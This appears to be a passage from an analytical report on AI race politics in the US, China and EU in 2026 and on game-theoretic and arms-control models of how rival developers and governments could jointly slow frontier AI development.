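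The industry's main complaint about state regulation is that fifty sets of rules slow companies down. The CCIA, an industry association, estimates that overriding state laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would bring in more tax. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions, but if it is even partly right, division between states is slowing AI adoption.

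### Data centres and the people next door

American regions compete for data centres, and many states offer them tax exemptions. But a data centre also causes local problems, including noise and heavy demand for water and electricity, while most of its computing serves people elsewhere. This is nearly the reverse of the earlier laboratory example, in which a region kept the benefit and shared the danger.

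On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving large industrial projects. Ohio had twenty of the measures. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 76% of voters in Urbana, Ohio, and 77% in Hubbard, Ohio, supported outright bans.

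The New Republic's headline *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) exaggerates the result, since the article reports that at least six localities voted for bans. Many other measures only cap a site's power demand, often at 25 megawatts, or last for a limited time, such as 180 days. One in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

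Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have organised, so these votes don't show what a typical town would choose. But a survey in August found that 75% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities, so opposition isn't confined to a few places.

The effect of local opposition to data centres on the AI race is hard to judge. A company that can't build in one county may build in the next, and existing centres become more valuable when new ones are harder to get approved. If enough places refuse, shortages of computing power could slow every American developer, but local opposition doesn't make developers test their models more carefully.

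### Chinese local governments compete with money

China's cities, towns and counties fit the second prediction better, although they mainly offer subsidies and there is little evidence that they weaken safety rules. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes a nationwide scramble for data centres in which some major cities are losing new investment to towns and counties. At one technology park outside Beijing, the municipal government gives companies free computing worth tens of millions of dollars, according to enikos.gr's *Το σχέδιο του για να κατακτήσει το μέλλον της Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) calls China's domestic AI competition brutal.

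UDN's *中國人工智慧熱潮 黨媒：地方跟風布局值得警惕* reports on a commentary in the *Economic Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, that criticizes Chinese local governments for starting AI projects because others have. According to the commentary, this copying has led to duplicate construction and wasted resources, and some officials treat how quickly a project gets going as a measure of their performance.

UDN compares this with the electric car maker Neta. Local governments competed for its factories, including some in places with no history of making cars. Neta then lost 18.3 billion yuan in three years, and the governments, the company and its investors all suffered.

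China's central government both intensifies and redirects this competition. Wang writes in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that the government made AI a strategic technology in 2017 and has since set up national funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures. About 80,000 Chinese AI companies have dissolved or deregistered in the past two years. Many Chinese financiers see signs of a bubble, but Wang thinks the state is more likely building an industry as it did with solar panels and electric cars, by financing many new companies at once.

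The *Economic Daily* calls on local governments to drop protectionist rules and coordinate their plans nationally. This would reduce duplication, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the race. Suppose ten cities each spend 1 billion yuan on similar computing centres when there is demand for only three. If the central government moved the other 7 billion to chip research, China would build fewer centres and might advance faster. The newspaper objects to waste, and UDN's report of its argument doesn't mention dangerous AI.

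Some local competition may also suit China's central government. Tilly Zhang, an analyst quoted in CNA's *China is betting on bigger tech hubs for growth*, says the country still needs local industrial competition, but without too many unqualified players in the same field.

This rivalry between Chinese cities probably doesn't count as political division. The cities compete for investment and their officials compete for recognition, but they all belong to one hierarchy and needn't dislike each other. China's leaders also have reasons to promote AI that are unrelated to local rivalry. The population is ageing and shrinking, so they want robots to replace retiring workers, and they want to depend less on the United States. Xi himself credits the state's ability to concentrate resources on major projects, which points to unity rather than division.

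### China as an argument against regulation

American leaders have repeatedly used competition with China to argue against limits on AI. In his executive order, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He also said, in a statement quoted by ASIS International, that without a single federal standard, "China will easily catch us in the AI race."

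Trump's stated reasons for the policy may not be his actual reasons. In the order, he also objects that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups, that some states require "ideological bias" in AI models, and that some regulate businesses beyond their borders. A politician could hold all three views even without competition from China.

Decisions in which rivalry and profit conflict are better evidence. One example is the sale of AI chips to China, which earns American companies money but gives Chinese developers computing power. In December 2025, the month of the executive order, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agreement followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly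 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

A government that feared China's progress above all else would probably have refused the sales. Supporters can reply that the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But company influence explains the combination of fewer rules at home and more sales abroad at least as well as rivalry with China does.

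The argument about China has had limited success. The Senate still voted overwhelmingly to keep state AI laws, and most voters preferred caution even when a poll question mentioned China. The argument seems to work best on Republicans, which fits Myrick's finding that foreign threats do little to bring the American parties together.

The same rivalry has helped both parties agree on measures aimed directly at China. In November 2026 the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip export restrictions to the annual defence bill. So the third prediction is partly right. Leaders do cite the rival to argue against caution at home, but they can't rely on winning, and it isn't clear that domestic division makes them try.

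### What the November 2026 elections changed

The elections made Congress less likely to override state AI laws, but they did not make strict federal rules easy to pass. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats, against 173 for Republicans, and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Democrats also flipped six governorships, bringing their total to 30.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war with Iran. The result would probably have favoured Democrats even if AI had not been a campaign issue.

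The division among AI developers described earlier had spread into national politics, and the AI industry spent money on both sides. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and is backed by the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million. Public First, funded by Amodei and other advocates of AI safety, spent more than $63 million on candidates who favour stricter rules.

Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17. But many of the 41 were in safe seats. The side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of twelve competitive races that had results by the next morning, according to White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

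On 19 November, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one. She may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. That could make the bill harder to pass, because a minority in the Senate can block most bills that lack 60 votes. Even if all 56 Democrats supported it, the bill would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and about 290 representatives.

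A deadlock would leave state laws in force and leave AI laboratories without a new federal safety law. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to write bills, so a compromise is possible.

### Europe had to agree in order to delay

The European Union relaxed the timetable of its main AI law, the AI Act of 2024, because enough of its governments agreed to do so. The Act imposes duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them until December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices until August 2028. It also tightened the rules by banning AI tools that make intimate images of people without their consent.

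If the member states had been too divided to change the law, the original duties would have taken effect on time. Changing the act requires the support of the European Parliament and at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France and Germany, the two most populous members, had both asked for a delay in November 2025.

Division may have contributed to the need for a delay. Many governments were late to name the authorities that would enforce the act, and standards bodies were late to write the technical standards that companies would follow. But companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in 2025. The European Commission was also worried that Europe's economy was growing more slowly than that of the United States.

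National interests had already threatened the act in 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for the most general AI models. France in particular had a promising developer, Mistral, to protect. The final law included such rules anyway. This is some evidence for the second prediction, since the three governments wanted lighter rules for their own industries, but a common European law limited how far they could go.

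### Comparing the three

Internal division explains the form of AI policy better than its pace.

| | Main division | Effect on policy | Stronger explanation for the push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | States against Washington; parties over China | Federal deadlock, with many state rules still in force | Expected profit and company influence |
| China | Local governments competing for investment | More spending, some of it wasted | National economic strategy and rivalry with the United States |
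| European Union | Governments with different industries to protect | Slow preparation, then agreement to delay | Weak growth and pressure from companies |

Private investors put $285 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to enikos.gr. Their profit motive didn't depend on hostility toward either party. With that much private money, American AI would probably have advanced quickly under a united government too, although such a government might have regulated it sooner.

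Rivalry with another country is harder to separate from expected profit, because both usually lead a government to support its own companies. In the United States, the two motives conflicted over chip exports, and the administration's decision suited Nvidia. In China, the wish to depend less on American technology seems to be a real motive, but Chinese leaders would want AI for their factories and hospitals even if relations with the United States were good.

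Across China, the EU and the United States, more divided governments do not consistently push AI harder. China promotes AI vigorously without competing parties, while the EU has 27 member governments and has moved more cautiously. The United States has bitterly opposed parties and the largest private investment, but it also has the largest technology companies and the deepest capital markets, so we can't tell which of these factors drive the investment.

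The new Congress could provide a better comparison, because from January 2027 a Democratic majority will face a Republican president while the rivalry with China continues. If division makes the government push AI harder, federal support for AI should grow or federal safety demands should weaken. If division causes paralysis, Congress should pass little AI legislation of either kind. Researchers would also have to track private investment, because a boom or a crash could change the pace of AI far more than anything Congress does.

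## How can rivals who distrust one another limit the risk?

Rivals can limit a shared risk without trusting each other if each can see what the other is doing and would lose by breaking their agreement. The AI agreements of 2026 mostly don't meet these conditions. Other measures reduce the prize, the number of racers or the hostility between them, and some don't require the rivals to agree.

### The prize for winning

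*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. They race from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain.

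The starting scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace for all three to maximise their combined payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be 6%.

To explain the difference, Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a laboratory will accept it. The danger adds up to a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance means that H is about 1.39. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers H by at least

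Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the answer is 0.0825. It comes from two steps:

1. Finishing a month earlier raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.75%. Of this, 0.25% comes from getting the money sooner and 2.5% from better odds of winning.
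2. A catastrophe would cost all three laboratories their stakes, but each counts only its own, which is a third of the total. It therefore refuses the delay unless the month removes three times 2.75%, or 8.25%.

Under a common rule, a reduction in risk of only 0.0025 would be enough to justify the same delay, because one of the laboratories gets the prize however fast they go.

If the contest ended, so that a head start no longer improved the odds of winning, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If the contest continued but each laboratory counted the full harm from its own speed, the chance would fall to 33%. The contest explains 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if one removes it first, and 39% if one removes it after the laboratories already count the full harm. The average is 65%, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.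 These figures are not measurements, because Gan chose κ to make the laboratories race at the assumed speed.

The windfall clause is a proposal to make the prize smaller. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest that AI companies promise to give away a large part of any extremely large profits, measured as a share of the world's economic output. The promise costs companies little while profits on that scale are unlikely. In Gan's model, cutting the prize by two thirds and changing nothing else lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to a race model and found that firms would gain from joining in a wide range of cases, especially when the competition was dangerous.

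The clause doesn't affect prizes other than profit. A founder who wants control of the technology, or a government that wants military superiority, would race as hard as before. A company with overwhelmingly powerful AI might also be able to ignore the courts meant to enforce its promise.

Publishing research could remove the prize altogether. If every laboratory published every finding immediately, nobody could get ahead, and in Gan's model the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals read what they publish. The model also includes only the danger that developers lose control of their systems, not the harm that people could do with published research.

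### The number of racers and their enmity

Gan's model gives a 53% chance of catastrophe with two laboratories, 75% with three and 81% with four. But the model assumes that total computing power falls when there are fewer laboratories. A merged company would keep both partners' computers and might move faster than either did alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues held the industry's total resources fixed and also found that having fewer firms can help.

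The main objection to mergers is that they concentrate power, which several founders of AI laboratories feared in the first place. A merger also removes a competitor that could have exposed the other company's mistakes or offered its worried employees jobs. Splitting control of the merged company among several owners would help, but they would have to agree on every important decision. Rival states can't merge, so mergers reduce competition only within a country.

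A government laboratory that enters the race may add another competitor. Even if its entry makes private rivals more careful, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, foreign governments might see the laboratory as a weapons programme and speed up their own work.

A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk by less than a common rule would. If one of Gan's three laboratories slowed almost to a stop, the other two would cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as the one from binding all three to a common rule.

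Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk more than removing a team. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the race described earlier between two ignorant teams carried a 50% risk of disaster. If the loser expected a share of the benefits and enmity fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the risk would drop to 17%.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. But OpenAI decides which projects qualify. Its leaders are unlikely to think that a company they distrust shares their values, so the promise is weakest between rivals who distrust one another, even though they need it most.

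### When can two firms slow down?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two firms would slow down without a government forcing them. Each firm can advance at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed g below one. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger may grow as that firm moves further past the threshold.

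A firm's own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β, which is smaller. The result depends on how dangerous it is to race from the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh reduce to a single rate, the effective hazard:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because both earn more by racing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they can both keep to the safety threshold or both race. Either is an equilibrium.
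- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to the threshold is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that both firms get if both race. The upper limit is the growth that one firm gives up by slowing down alone. Between these limits, the firms are in an assurance game.

Suppose a firm racing at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Safety research advances at half of full speed, and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The limits are then 5% and 10%. With a hazard of 9% a year, keeping to the threshold is worth 4.0 years of current profits to each firm, while racing is worth 3.4. If safety research advanced at 90% of full speed, the limits would fall to 1% and 2%, so faster safety research makes restraint possible at lower levels of danger.

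A leader who slows down must let the follower catch up, after which both advance in step with the threshold. A leader already far beyond the threshold races on, because waiting for safety research to catch up would take too long and expose it to too much danger in the meantime. Firms that wait until the danger is obvious before slowing down may therefore wait too long.

### What hidden capabilities do

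Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, because companies use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival reacts. The table shows how long the delay can be before restraint breaks down, using the same invented figures and assuming that the hazard is constant above the threshold.

| Hazard per year | Longest delay that restraint can survive |
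| --- | --- |
| 4% | None: both firms race even with full information |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7.5% | 2.7 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Even in the lower rows, restraint isn't guaranteed. With any delay at all, mutual racing is also an equilibrium, however high the hazard.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. An embedded evaluator, an outside organisation with continuing access to a company's unreleased work, could shorten the delay in revealing this progress. They mention METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, as a possible evaluator.

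The case for openness is weaker when rivals have no agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager show that revealing capabilities can either reduce or increase the risk. Racers have less reason to cut corners if they learn that they are far apart, because doing so is unlikely to change who wins, but more reason if they learn that they are almost level. Which effect is stronger depends on how close the racers are and how much a small lead matters.

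These findings are compatible because they involve different uses of information. In Fudenberg and Koh's work, it helps firms catch anyone who breaks a deal, while in the work of Emery-Xu and colleagues, racers without a deal use it to decide how hard to race. An evaluator might get most of the benefit by reporting only whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit, without revealing how its best model compares with a rival's.

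### When nobody knows where the danger starts

The two firms in this model know where the safety threshold is, but AI developers do not. An experiment in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

In one experiment, 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student had 20 chips to keep or contribute. The first ten cost €0.10 each to contribute and the next ten cost €1 each. Every contributed chip paid €0.05 to each group member. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15.

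When the threshold was exactly 150 chips, the students could meet it by contributing 15 each. A student who then held back the five expensive chips would save €4.75, after allowing for the lost €0.05 on each, but would cause a loss of €15. Contributing was therefore worthwhile as long as the others did too, and most groups reached the threshold. Groups also did well when the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, as long as they knew the threshold.

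Cooperation collapsed when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. Within that range, an extra chip lowered the chance of a loss by only about one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the contributor. With the €0.05 payment, the contributor got back €0.20 from a chip that cost €1, while the group as a whole gained €2. Uncertainty had therefore turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if everyone contributed, but each student did better by holding back.

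The students could propose targets and make pledges before contributing, but those in groups with an uncertain threshold didn't keep their pledges. Something similar could happen if AI companies promised only to stop before their systems became dangerous. They could instead agree on a limit that everyone can observe, such as an amount of computing power. But in the experiment, failure automatically led to a loss of €15. A company that crossed an agreed limit might suffer no harm, so the agreement would have to include a penalty.

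### Making cheating costly

Inspections can deter cheating even if they don't catch every cheat. If a rival would gain 10 by secretly breaking an agreement but lose 50 if exposed, including that 10, a one-in-five chance of exposure is enough to remove the incentive. This holds only if exposure comes before the cheat has won the race.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows that bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in December 1987, agreeing to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors watched missiles being destroyed, visited declared sites at short notice, and permanently monitored one missile plant in each country from outside.

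The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. Each side could still watch the other by satellite, but they had no inspectors to settle the argument and no court that both would obey. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that it did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the forbidden type and so made a deal between only two rivals less attractive.

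The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A country that suspects another can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the five permanent members can veto any action against themselves. The Soviet Union expanded its secret programme despite signing the treaty. Negotiators spent years on a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets and biodefence research.

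The difference in inspections does not fully explain why the INF Treaty worked and the convention failed. Governments may agree to inspections mainly where they are easy. Missiles are large and have few other uses, while a fermenter can make either vaccines or weapons. The two superpowers could also give up intermediate-range missiles because they kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) identifies a further obstacle: inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance may also show an enemy where to attack.

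The largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city and are hard to hide, so inspectors could find them and count their chips. It's much harder to tell what the chips are doing, and a finished model can be copied in secret. Rivals could therefore check an agreement on the amount of computing power more easily than one on how a government uses its models.

### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that, as Fudenberg and Koh describe it, urged the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. The heads of three rival laboratories soon supported him.

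These statements may have raised each company's confidence that the others would accept restraint, which helps in an assurance game. But they were not an agreement on speed, and by early December the companies had not announced one. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mostly protect the existing companies from competition. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could also violate competition law. Gan thinks regulators should treat agreements on research speed differently from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that exempting speed agreements would be harmless.

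The commitments to embedded evaluators are more specific. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to having them and that Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. The idea had some precedent, since METR had published a pilot assessment of risks from companies' internal AI agents in May. It is still unclear how much the new evaluators will see and whether they may share their findings with competitors. An evaluator who reports only to the company's board might improve its safety work but would not help rivals detect cheating.

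### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent committee of its board.

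Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and leaves the reward for getting ahead unchanged. Audits could still push laboratories to do more safety work. In the model, if every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. With a common rule on speed as well, it would fall to 4%. The accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety work, so even the fall to 54% is hypothetical.

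By early December, the companies had set deadlines, but none had arrived yet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

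The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in strict requirements, but her question is fair when each company hires its own auditor. The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the results, and unpublished audits do little to shorten the delay that makes cheating attractive in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

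### Talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month they agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the Chinese version keeps the term "AI". In November, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that the talks were also meant to cover good practice in testing advanced models. UDN reported that the next round was set for the 27th, apparently of November.

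A channel for reporting incidents can work between governments that distrust each other, because neither wants to mistake an accident for an attack. They have less reason to report an embarrassing accident that the other side hasn't noticed, and the channel doesn't slow the race.

Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions this agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

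This promise resembles the Biological Weapons Convention more than the INF Treaty. Each government has its own reasons not to let a machine start a war, so the promise may hold in peacetime, but it would be harder to keep in a crisis. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

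The race itself continued. Days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead and the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, which makes a binding limit on the pace of AI development unlikely while he is in office. The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

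### Which measures work without trust?

The table assumes that the racers expect one another to cheat if it pays.

| Measure | Does it work without trust? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Merging laboratories | Yes, within one country | Concentrates power |
| Windfall clause | Yes, while courts can enforce it | The winner may become too powerful to sue |
| Limit on computing power, with inspections | Yes, if inspectors detect cheating early | Hidden data centres and countries outside the deal |
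| Embedded evaluators | Yes, if all sides accept the evaluator and see its findings | May reveal that the race is close |
| Incident channel | Mostly | Doesn't affect speed |
| Unchecked promise about military AI | No | Nobody can prove a breach |
| Promise to help a rival that is ahead | No | The company decides whether the rival deserves help |

Even a rival that trusts the present government has to consider the next one. Partisan hostility has made American commitments abroad less reliable, and a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate. The White House accord and the Shenzhen understanding did not need those votes because they bypassed Congress, but a later president can drop either of them just as easily. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi at the Shenzhen meeting that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump,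 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

An agreement can allow for this by proceeding in small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other backs out. In the earlier assurance game, a racer had to be more than two thirds sure that its rival would be careful before it would risk being careful itself. If small steps and early warning raised its payoff for being careful against a fast rival from 0 to 1, it would need to be only 50% sure. The agreement in the earlier example had a 60% chance of surviving the rival's next election, so it would then be worth keeping.
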